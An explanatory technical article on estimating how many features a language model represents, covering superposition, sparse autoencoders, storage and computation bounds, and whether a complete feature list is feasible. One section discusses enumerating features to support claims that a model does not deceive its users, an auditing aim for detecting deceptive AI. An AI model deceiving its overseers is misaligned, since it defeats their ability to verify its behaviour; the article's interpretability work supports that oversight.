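# Estimates of how many features a language model has, and what they show about complete interpretability

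## Features, superposition and the idea of listing everything a model represents

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such a network by breaking its internal computation into parts that a person can understand. The parts researchers mostly look for are called features. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this is in Arabic" or "this clause describes music", that the model represents internally and can use.

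Nobody knows how many features a large model has. The number matters to AI safety because some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and check the list for anything dangerous, while others think nobody could ever finish such a list. Both camps cite figures, which come from theorems about high-dimensional geometry, small networks trained on synthetic data, or large dictionaries that a second network learned from a production model. These figures measure different things, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

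### Activations, directions and features

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's working state for a token is a list of numbers called activations. The length of the list, $d$, is the layer's width. The list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit of the network, called a neuron.

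In language models, it seems rare for a neuron to stand for just one thing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

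So researchers look at directions instead of single neurons. Suppose a layer has just two neurons and represents two properties of the text. The model adds the vector (0.6, 0.8) to the activations when the text is in French and (0.8, −0.6) when it is about music, each scaled by the strength of the property. For a text with French at strength 1 and music at strength 0.5, the activations come to (1.0, 0.5). A later part of the network can recover the strength of French with one weighted sum, 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the strength of music with another, 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both results are exactly right because the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles). Each property changes the activations of both neurons, so neither neuron on its own stands for French or music.

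Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave the general form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Much of the later debate uses their terms. A representation is linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Only the sum has to be linear. The strength of a feature such as "this text is in French" may be a very complicated function of the text. A feature is linearly accessible if one weighted sum of the activations returns its strength. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes precise the distinction between storage and access, since a layer can store features as directions without all of them being linearly accessible.

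The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real models work this way. There is decent evidence for it, since simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behavior in a targeted way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that models represent many things as directions, from a strong form, that they represent everything this way. He accepts the weak form and doubts the strong one. On his account, a long enough catalog would describe the whole model only if the strong form holds and each direction also has a single meaning that people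 can understand.

What counts as a feature is less settled still. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions:

- Any function of the input. But then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", whereas the features that researchers keep finding look more basic than that, and the same ones turn up in different models.
- A property that humans can understand. This excludes whatever a model has picked up and people haven't. Their example is a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on before any chemist recognized it.
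- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

They wrote the paper with the dedicated-neuron definition in mind, but called it slightly circular and declined to commit to any of the three definitions. In a footnote, they conceded that this definition helps little with features that researchers have only hypothesized or have only seen sharing neurons with others, and such features are much more common.

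Researchers still use "feature" to mean different things, so a count of features depends on which meaning is used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that interpretability papers call features: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (connected parts that together produce some of the model's behavior).

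### Superposition, sparsity and interference

In the French-and-music example, the layer has only two dimensions, so it has no room for a third direction at right angles to the first two. A layer of width $d$ has room for $d$ such directions. But a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap instead of being exactly orthogonal. This is called superposition.

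Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small network. It compresses the values of five made-up features of differing importance into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all five values from them. To reconstruct a feature, it takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The researchers varied the features' sparsity, which is the fraction of the time each one is zero. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, using one dimension for each. At 80% sparsity, it stored only four features, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

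The extra features cause interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another. Interference does almost no harm between two features represented by opposite arrows. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading of its opposite is −1, and the ReLU turns that into zero. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel.

The pentagon is tighter, with neighboring corners 72° apart. A feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor and −0.81 to the readings of the two corners further off (the cosines of 72° and 144°). The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative constant can remove the 0.31, so the network can tell which feature is active as long as only one is. If two corners that are not neighbors are active together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the corner between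 them has the strongest reading, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, even though its feature is inactive.

Sparsity determines how often this happens. If the five features switch on independently, two or more are active together in about 26% of cases at 80% sparsity and about 8% at 90%. When features are rarer, the network loses less to interference, so more of them are worth storing.

Features of language are plausibly very rare. In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example. Language models have information about several of them, although their names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and there seem to be more such people than any model has neurons. This doesn't show that real models pack features the way the five-feature network does, and Elhage and colleagues write that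 it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Superposition is also a more specific idea than polysemanticity. Both neurons in the French-and-music example are polysemantic, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis. When there are more features than axes, no rotation can do this, which makes the features hard to list.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

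The main tool for pulling features back out of superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a large set of units, called latents, each with its own direction $d_i$, and it rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \ldots$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength of latent $i$. Training rewards two things. The sum should land close to $x$, and the strengths should total as little as possible, which keeps most latents at zero for any given token. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of this kind on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The smallest dictionary had 512 latents and the largest 131,072.

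Many papers call the latents features, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on and "latent" for a direction that the autoencoder learned. This distinction is worth keeping because the training objective measures only how accurately the dictionary can reconstruct the activations from a few latents, not what the model does with those activations. Researchers hope that the latents will line up with the model's own directions, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

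Smith gives a simple example of a dictionary learning the wrong features. A model represents colored shapes with six directions, three for color and three for shape. A dictionary with spare latents can instead learn nine, one for each combination of color and shape. The sparsity penalty favors this because it grows with total latent strength. If "red" and "triangle" are orthogonal directions of length 1, both at strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single "red triangle" latent has a strength of about 1.41. In the extreme case, a dictionary could assign one latent to every data point, which would explain nothing.

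*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that failing to find a clean latent for a variable doesn't prove that the model lacks it, since the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

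### Why anyone wants a complete list

Safety researchers want to be able to claim that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing alone can't justify that claim. Machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, as *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out, but the claim must hold even in the worst case, on inputs unlike any that were tested. Researchers could in principle go through a list of features, but they can't go through every possible activation vector, because the volume of that space grows exponentially with its dimension.

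In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed enumerating all of a model's features, which they wrote would give "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", meaning a way to make claims about all of those units. A partial list is enough to show that a model contains a certain feature, but a complete list would also support negative claims, for instance that certain types of circuit do not exist anywhere in the model. It might also catch "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody thought to test for, since a person who goes through every feature doesn't need to know beforehand what to look for. Olah, a co-author, wrote the following year that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

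Elhage and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a negative claim about deception should concern how a model uses its features, namely that none of the "deceptive behavior" features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. They didn't quite want the claim that a model has no such feature, because a model that needs to represent the world will also represent the unsavory behavior in it. A model that can summarize a spy novel, for example, presumably has some representation of deception.

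That claim is considerably harder to support. It requires an account of how features connect as well as a list of them. The list must still be almost complete, because a single missing deception-related feature could be the one that takes part in circuit X. Elhage and colleagues also wanted accounts that hold across the full range of inputs and beyond it, not just for one narrow kind of text.

In a network without superposition, whose features line up with its neurons, one could list the features by going through the neurons. For this reason the 2022 paper calls any method that can enumerate the features a "solution to superposition". It describes three approaches: training models that have no superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on the first and concluded that it doesn't work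 for language models. They could get rid of the superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, because a neuron that covers several features ambiguously gives a lower loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) than one that covers a single feature and ignores the rest. In their smallest example, with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, the loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

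This leaves searching for directions after training, usually with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that with this approach "it's no longer easy to know how many features you have to enumerate". Researchers can't infer this number from the number of neurons, or from the number of latents, which they choose themselves.

### From capacity to a verdict

Arguments about whether a complete list is feasible tend to follow the same four steps, whatever their conclusion. The first is to estimate capacity, the largest number of features that a layer of a given width could hold under stated assumptions. The second is to infer from the capacity how many features the model has. The third is to estimate the computing power needed to find those features and the labor needed to examine them. The last is to judge from these requirements whether the list is feasible.

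The usual argument about capacity is that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with a model's width. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that, under the superposition hypothesis, the number of concepts a model can represent may also grow exponentially. Estimating how many it does represent requires a further assumption about how much of this capacity it uses. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a model with width 10,000 in a world with 10 million features. The model might put a million of those features into superposition, or it might represent only ten.

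*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which studies Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, connects the number of features to the compute needed to find them. It lists "Getting All the Features and Compute" among its open problems and suggests that autoencoders needing less compute and data could help. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty. For a truly large model, they expected to start with a table of the activations of millions of neurons across billions of tokens, and to factor it into something perhaps a thousand or more times larger.

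There are two opposite views on whether all of a model's features can be listed. One is that the task is hopeless because there are too many features for anyone ever to find and check, so a safety plan that needs the full list will fail. Olah raised the possibility in 2023 that there might be "too many features to understand", though he hoped that some higher-level organization among them would help. The other view is that the task is very large but tractable. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, its announcement of the results of Bricken and colleagues, that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models looked like one of "engineering rather than science".

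## How many features a layer can store, according to theory

The claim that capacity grows exponentially with width comes from a short calculation about random directions. Take a layer of width $d$ and build a direction for each of $m$ features by flipping a coin for every coordinate, with heads giving $+1/\sqrt{d}$ and tails $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Every direction built this way has length 1. The overlap of two such directions is their cosine, which here is an average of $d$ random signs, so it usually comes out near zero, at around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, bounds the chance of a larger overlap. For any tolerance $e$,

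$$P(|\cos| > e) \le 2\exp(-de^2/2).$$

There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs of features, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds the tolerance is less than $m^2\exp(-de^2/2)$. If that number is below 1, at least one set of coin flips must produce $m$ directions with no overlap above $e$. This works for every $m$ up to

$$m \approx \exp(de^2/4).$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng use this argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) as a step toward their main theorems.

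For $d$ = 4,096, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, a tolerance of 0.1 gives about 28,000 directions and a tolerance of 0.2 gives about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Doubling the tolerance raises the count to the fourth power, while doubling the width only squares it, because the exponent depends on the square of the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05 the formula gives 13, which is useless because the layer has room for 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions. Any estimate of exponential capacity therefore depends on a choice of tolerance, even if the tolerance isn't stated.

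The formula guarantees that this many directions fit. A better arrangement might fit more, but the gain is fairly limited. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that $m$ directions with overlaps below $e$ need a width of at least order $\log m/(e^2\log(1/e))$, so the exponent can improve by a factor of order $\log(1/e)$ at most. The overlaps also can't all be zero once there are more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites the Welch bound, under which the largest overlap is at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. In a layer of width 4,096 with twice as many features as dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.011, and this minimum approaches 1/64, or about 0.016, as the number of features grows.

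A bigger problem is that the formula concerns pairs of directions, while a layer's activations are usually a sum of many. If five active features at strength 1 each overlap by 0.2 with a sixth, the sixth can have a reading of 1 even though it is off. Good separation between pairs doesn't rule this out. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each 120° from the other two, the widest possible spacing. Any one of the features is easy to read when it is active alone. But when all three are active at equal strength, the directions sum to zero, and the activations are identical to those for an input with no active features, so no method could use them to tell the two inputs apart.

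A useful estimate of how many features a layer can store should count only those whose values can be recovered when several are active. That number depends heavily on which recovery methods are allowed.

### When any method of recovery is allowed

The amount of information a layer can carry does little to limit how many features it can store. If each of 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the layer can carry 32,768 bits, while specifying which 30 of a billion features are active takes only about 790. With unlimited precision there would be no limit. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to store two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number, by rounding the first to one of a few levels and using the second to set the position between that level and the next. They doubt that models do this pervasively. One obstacle is that the scheme needs functions with sudden jumps, which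 a network can only approximate with very steep slopes.

The more relevant theory is compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Suppose a layer has one dimension and stores two features, A and B, as opposites, so that the activation equals the strength of A minus the strength of B. An activation of 0.5 could mean A = 0.5 and B = 0, or A = 0.7 and B = 0.2, among other combinations. A standard method called basis pursuit selects the combination with the smallest total strength, which is A = 0.5 and B = 0. This is correct whenever only one of the features is active.

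The same method works at scale. Classical theorems from 2006 show that there are sets of directions from which basis pursuit recovers the exact strengths of all $m$ features, for every combination of at most $k$ active ones, if the width is of order

$$d \sim k\log(m/k).$$

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that recovery by this method fails sharply once the width falls below roughly this value, and that researchers have used the bound to estimate how much superposition is possible.

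With the unknown constant set to 1 and $d$ = 4,096, the formula allows about 10<sup>61</sup> features if 30 are active at once and about 250 million if 300 are. Both numbers depend on the directions having the restricted isometry property, which means that the encoding roughly preserves the length of every sparse combination of features. The three directions in the plane don't have this property, because a nonzero combination of them adds up to zero. Suitably random directions have it with high probability, but training a language model isn't guaranteed to produce directions that have it. The theorems also assume that whoever is decoding already knows the directions. Finding unknown directions is a separate problem, so a layer could store features that its network reads easily but a researcher can't identify.

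### Fixing the number of active features or fixing their density

In the compressed sensing formula, the number of features is exponential in the width only if $k$ stays the same as features are added. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 paper that this isn't so in their toy model. There each feature is active with a fixed probability, its density $p$. Adding features then increases the number active at once, since $k$ is about $pm$. Substituting this into the formula gives

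$$d \ge c\,m\,p\ln(1/p),$$

where $c$ is an unknown constant. For a given density, the number of features is now proportional to the width. Doubling the width doubles the limit, where the packing formula would square it.

The limit can still be very high. With $c$ = 1 and $d$ = 4,096, a density of one in a thousand allows about 0.6 million features, of which about 590 are active at once. A density of one in a million allows about 300 million features, of which about 300 are active at once. Even 0.6 million is almost 150 times the width.

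Elhage and colleagues applied this limit to their toy network. The network doesn't run basis pursuit, so their proof first turns it into a compressed sensing algorithm. If the encoding has the restricted isometry property and the network reconstructs every sparse input accurately enough, then keeping only the $k$ largest outputs and adjusting their values until they reproduce the activations exactly is a valid recovery method. All such methods need a known minimum width, so the network needs at least that width too.

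They called the linear limit "good news" for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. But the limit also rises quickly as features get rarer, which they hoped was an artifact of the proof.

The limit for a language model depends on how common its additional features are. If every new feature is as common as the old ones, the limit is linear in width. If new features are so rare that the number active at once never rises, the limit is exponential in width. Language is probably somewhere in between. For example, if the $n$-th most common feature had a density proportional to $1/n$, the number active at once would grow with the logarithm of $m$, and the limit on $m$ would grow roughly like the exponential of the square root of the width, which is still far faster than linear. I would not put much weight on any specific density, but the example shows that a linear limit depends on an assumption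 about the data as much as on geometry.

### When each feature needs a single weighted sum

Basis pursuit solves an optimization problem for each input. A neuron in the next layer can't do that, because it starts by taking one weighted sum of the activations. So for the network to use a feature directly, the feature should be linearly accessible, which is a much stronger requirement than being recoverable by basis pursuit.

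Suppose each of the two opposite features in one dimension is independently on (strength 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading of either feature explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. Adding a ReLU to remove the false readings raises the fraction to $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 99% at a density of 1%. A linear probe on this layer would therefore get a mediocre score for a feature that the network can read almost perfectly.

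Garg and colleagues worked out what linear accessibility costs in general. Each feature $j$ has a direction $a_j$, which the layer adds to its activations, and a probe $b_j$, which holds the weights for reading the feature back. If the features have strengths $z_j$, the reading of feature $i$ is

$$\hat z_i = z_i\langle b_i,a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\langle b_i,a_j\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of one vector's entries using the other's as weights. The last term is the interference. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within some error $t$ of the true strength, for every combination of at most $k$ active features with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough, and that no layer can manage with less than order

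$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

For a fixed number of active features $k$, the number of features a layer can store can still be exponential in its width. But the width has to grow almost as fast as the square of $k$, whereas in compressed sensing it only has to grow in proportion to $k$.

The proof that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough reuses the packing estimate. Each feature gets a random direction, which also serves as its probe, and all overlaps between directions are below $t/k$. At most $k$ active features can interfere with a reading, each by less than $t/k$, so the total error is less than $t$. Putting $e = t/k$ into the packing formula gives a width of about $4k^2\ln m/t^2$.

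The lower bound is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. Each probe's response to each feature can be entered in a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature. Because every response passes through a layer of width $d$, the table has rank at most $d$, which means that all its rows can be built from at most $d$ of them. By Alon's theorem, a table whose diagonal entries are close to 1 and whose other entries are all tiny must have large rank. So when $d$ is too small, some probe must respond by more than $t/k$ to a feature other than its own.

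One such response isn't enough to make a reading wrong. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every subset of $m/(4k+1)$ features and conclude that each subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for at least one probe to respond wrongly to $2k$ features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. When those $k$ features are on together, the probe registers more than $k \times t/k = t$ for a feature that is off, which violates the requirement.

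The number of features a layer can store depends heavily on $k$, the number active at once. If the constant in the lower bound is 1 and $d$ = 4,096, the bound permits about 160 million features when 30 are active at once. With 300 active, it permits only about 390, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so there is no room for superposition. The maximum number of features equals the number of dimensions when $k = \sqrt{d}$, which here is 64 active features.

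There are good reasons not to take these figures literally. Nobody knows the true constants, and they appear in an exponent. The bound also doesn't rule out 160 million features, but it doesn't show that they fit. The explicit construction from random directions guarantees far fewer. At an error of 0.5, it guarantees 28,000 features with five active at once, and fewer than 4,096 with six. The conclusion that 300 active features leave "no superposition at all" applies the formula well outside the range where Garg and colleagues proved it. Their proof requires $m$ to be larger than $5k^3/t^2$, which is about 540 million features at an error of 0.5.

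Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the scaling. Garg and colleagues prove a version of the lower bound for features that are either on or off, where each probe only has to distinguish the two states. If a ReLU probe can do this, so can a plain weighted sum with a suitable threshold. The ReLU helped a great deal in the example of the two opposite features, but it failed whenever both were on, and a guarantee for every combination has to include that case.

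They also show that features can be linearly accessible without having nearly orthogonal directions. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Each probe needs to be nearly orthogonal only to the *other* features' directions. In high dimensions, Garg and colleagues can make all of the directions nearly parallel to one another and still read every feature, with a width of the same order as before. This requires longer vectors, however. If every direction and probe has a length close to 1, the directions have to be nearly orthogonal. Counting nearly orthogonal directions is thus a reasonable but inexact way to think about capacity.

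### Typical inputs instead of the worst case

A guarantee for every combination of $k$ features is very demanding because it must hold even for the one combination, out of an astronomical number, whose interference all points the same way. Training improves a language model's average performance over text, so it does little to prepare the model for a combination that never comes up.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what happens without this requirement. He fixes a set of at most $k$ active features, draws all the directions at random, and asks how likely it is that every reading comes out within $t$ of the truth. In the absence of noise, the chance of failure is at most $\delta$ if

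$$d \ge \frac{2k}{t^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The width now grows in proportion to $k$, as in compressed sensing, even though the decoder still takes only one weighted sum per feature.

This is because random interference mostly cancels. Each overlap has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case, $k$ of them add up to something proportional to $k/\sqrt{d}$, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping the total below a fixed threshold therefore requires a width $d$ proportional to $k^2$ in the worst case, but only to $k$ in the typical case.

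This formula has an explicit constant, so it gives actual numbers. With $d$ = 4,096, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it guarantees about 130,000 features with 30 active at once. The table compares this with the other results for the same width. "None" means the formula gives fewer than 4,096 features. For a guarantee, this means the formula doesn't show that superposition is possible, and for a limit, it means the formula rules superposition out.

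| Requirement | 5 active | 30 active | 300 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recovery method, every combination (compressed sensing, constant set to 1) | 10<sup>356</sup> | 10<sup>61</sup> | 250 million |
| One weighted sum, every combination: limit from Garg and colleagues, constant set to 1 | 10<sup>115</sup> | 160 million | none |
| One weighted sum, every combination: guaranteed by random directions, error 0.5 | 28,000 | none | none |
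| One weighted sum, 99% chance of success: guaranteed by Vompa, error 0.5 | 10<sup>42</sup> | 130,000 | none |

The rows with a constant of 1 only illustrate how the formulas behave. Even so, the differences between columns are much larger than any plausible uncertainty about the mathematics. Going from 5 to 30 active features lowers the estimate in most rows by dozens of orders of magnitude, so an estimate of capacity is close to meaningless unless it specifies how many features are active at once.

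Vompa's result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. For any particular set of directions, some combinations of features can still fail, and some must if the layer is too narrow for the worst-case guarantee, but these combinations are rare. A trained model can therefore store more features than the worst-case bound allows, with occasional failures. Those failures matter much more for claims about every possible input, including inputs that an adversary designs.

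The guarantee no longer holds with 300 active features, and not only because the proof is conservative. If every active feature has strength 1, the interference on an inactive feature is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300/4096}$, or about 0.27. About 3% of the inactive features would then have readings above 0.5. In a layer with 10,000 features, that is over 300 false readings, about as many as there are active features. Vompa checked this kind of normal approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The observed failure rates approached the predicted ones as failures became rare.

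If features are independent and equally common, a trained network that arranges them carefully can do only a little better on average than random directions. Shi and colleagues show that the sum of all squared overlaps between $m$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions is at least $m(m-d)/d$. For random directions, the sum is about $m(m-1)/d$. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the lower bound is only about 4% below the sum for random directions.

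Real features aren't independent, though, so a network can let features overlap if they rarely occur together. Overlap can even help when two features are evidence for each other, as with Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", which can point in similar directions. It becomes a problem with unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July. His theorem covers none of this, since it assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active. He writes that the connection to how language models work "remains speculative".

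Language models also may not be limited to a single weighted sum. A network with many layers could refine its estimates step by step, subtracting the interference from the features it has already identified. Vompa therefore argues that a model might store features more densely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can read, because the autoencoder's encoder makes only one pass. If he is right, dictionaries could miss features for a reason unrelated to their size.

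His test of this on a real model gave mixed results. He replaced the activations of one layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with reconstructions from different autoencoders, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose by 0.10 with an ordinary one-pass encoder, and by 0.04 with an encoder that picked out one latent at a time over 32 steps. But an encoder that revised all of its estimates together over 16 steps did worse than the one-pass version, raising the loss by 0.13. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large activations in language models, which the one-at-a-time method can remove early. The results show that the choice of decoder matters, but they aren't direct evidence that the model holds features that a linear reading can't recover.

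### When false readings cost nothing

Every limit on linear reading so far assumes that inactive features should have readings near zero. Without this assumption, the number of nearly orthogonal directions doesn't limit how many features a layer can store. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has $m$ feature directions spaced equally around a circle, and one feature is active at strength 1. Its own reading is 1, and every other reading is lower. With 100 features, the two neighbors have readings of 0.998. The largest reading identifies the active feature for any $m$, as long as only one feature is active and the numbers are precise enough.

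The loss wouldn't penalize this arrangement if it scored only the reading of the active feature and ignored all the others. The network wouldn't need a ReLU either, because false readings wouldn't increase the loss. Elhage and colleagues make a related point in comparing their work with neuroscience, writing that a network can tolerate a very extreme degree of superposition if it only has to represent one item at a time. So the need for nearly orthogonal directions depends on what the loss penalizes and how many features are active together, as well as on geometry.

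One objection is that ignoring false readings makes the task unrealistically easy. In the circle with 100 features, switching on one feature gives 33 features a reading above 0.5, including itself. A later layer that treated all 33 as active would be wrong about 32 of them. A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which imposes tighter limits. Both reading features and computing with them require some way to keep false readings low.

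The reply seems mostly right to me for layers whose features feed many later computations, but it doesn't restore a fixed ceiling.

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token and doesn't directly measure how accurately a feature can be read. Interference that doesn't change the prediction doesn't increase the loss, so a model could have large overlaps between features that are never active together, or that later layers don't have to distinguish. The tolerance $e$ in the packing formula can therefore vary between pairs of features in the same layer, depending on how the rest of the network uses them.

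## How many features a network can compute with, according to theory

The limits on storage apply to a layer that already holds its features, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones. A model that represents "this text is in French" and "this text is about music" might need "this is a French text about music" to predict the next word. Theorists mostly study a simple version of this, in which every feature is either true (1) or false (0) and only a few are true at once. Each new feature is the AND of two old ones, so it is true only when both are.

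One neuron can compute the AND of two features by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, which gives 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Using a separate neuron for every AND avoids superposition, but the number of neurons needed rises quickly, since 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs. The theory is about how many ANDs a network can compute if the ANDs share neurons.

Computing the answers is more demanding than storing them. A network that computes them uses the same weights for every input, so those weights must specify, for every AND, which two features go into it and where the result goes. A layer that only stores the answers needs room for just the few that are true on the current input, which is why the number it can store may be exponential in its width.

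### Counting the settings a network needs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a limit from this. They prove that a network computing $m'$ features needs at least order $m'\log m'$ parameters and order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons. Equivalently, a network with $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most order

$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

features. They describe this as the first limit on computing in superposition that grows more slowly than an exponential.

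The proof counts the different tasks a single architecture must be able to perform. Suppose a network must compute three ANDs and deliver the results on three outputs in a specified order, of which there are six. If the same architecture can produce all six orders and only its parameters differ, it needs at least six parameter settings, and specifying one of them takes at least $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits. For $m'$ ANDs there are $m'!$ orders, and $\log_2(m'!)$ is roughly $m'\log_2 m'$. A million ANDs therefore need about 18.5 million bits.

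Adler and Shavit make this rigorous by treating the network as a way to send messages. Each message is assigned an order of the outputs, and the sender transmits the parameters of a network with that order. The receiver runs the network on $m'$ test inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND true, and recovers the order, and so the message, by noting which output responds to each input. If most orders had parameters shorter than $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, the scheme would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

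Real networks make mistakes, so the proof also has to work when some answers are wrong. It uses only orders that differ from one another on many test inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. The receiver can then pick the order that best matches the network's answers. If 10% of the answers are wrong, computing a million ANDs still takes about 14.5 million bits.

Converting the bound on bits into a bound on neurons requires two more assumptions, that each layer's weights form an $n \times n$ table and that each weight holds a constant number of bits. With a fixed number of layers, the total number of bits is then proportional to $n^2$. The bound on bits needs no assumptions about the network's internal structure, including its wiring and activation function.

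The theorem covers lists of pairwise ANDs and "neural permutation", the task of moving each feature to a new position. The method extends to other families of tasks, as long as the family is large. Shi and colleagues write in their survey that the result concerns a network able to compute every task in a family. It does not apply to any single task, and some single tasks can be described very briefly. For example, "Compute the AND of every pair, in alphabetical order" is one sentence however many features there are.

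Nobody gives a language model a numbered list of outputs to fill, so Adler and Shavit also consider networks that may deliver their results in any order. If the network makes no errors, this hardly reduces the number of bits needed, because the parameters still have to specify which pairs to combine. When there are as many ANDs as input features $m$, that takes about $\log_2(m/2)$ bits per AND. If errors are allowed as well, Adler and Shavit can only prove that the number of bits must be at least proportional to $m'$, without the logarithm.

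### A network that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes pairwise ANDs with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, which shows that the lower bound on network size for this task is not far below the size a network needs.

In their encoding, each feature has a small random set of neurons, and switching the feature on adds 1 to every neuron in its set. To read a feature, the network averages the values of the neurons in its set. If the feature is on, the average is about 1. If it is off, a few of its neurons may also belong to active features, but the average stays close to 0. Rounding each average to 0 or 1 recovers the exact list of active features.

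To compute an AND, the network gives the *result* its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. It reads both inputs, adds them to every neuron in the channel and subtracts 1. Each neuron then holds 1 if both inputs are on, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Because channels overlap, they also pick up some stray activity. The next layer averages over each channel to reduce this activity, encodes the results in the same way as the original features, and removes the remaining error by rounding. The results are then exactly 0 or 1, so they can serve as inputs to further computation.

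This works badly for an input used in very many ANDs, because switching it on half-fills all of their channels. The construction separately handles any input used in more than the fourth root of $m'$ ANDs, which is about 32 when there are a million ANDs.

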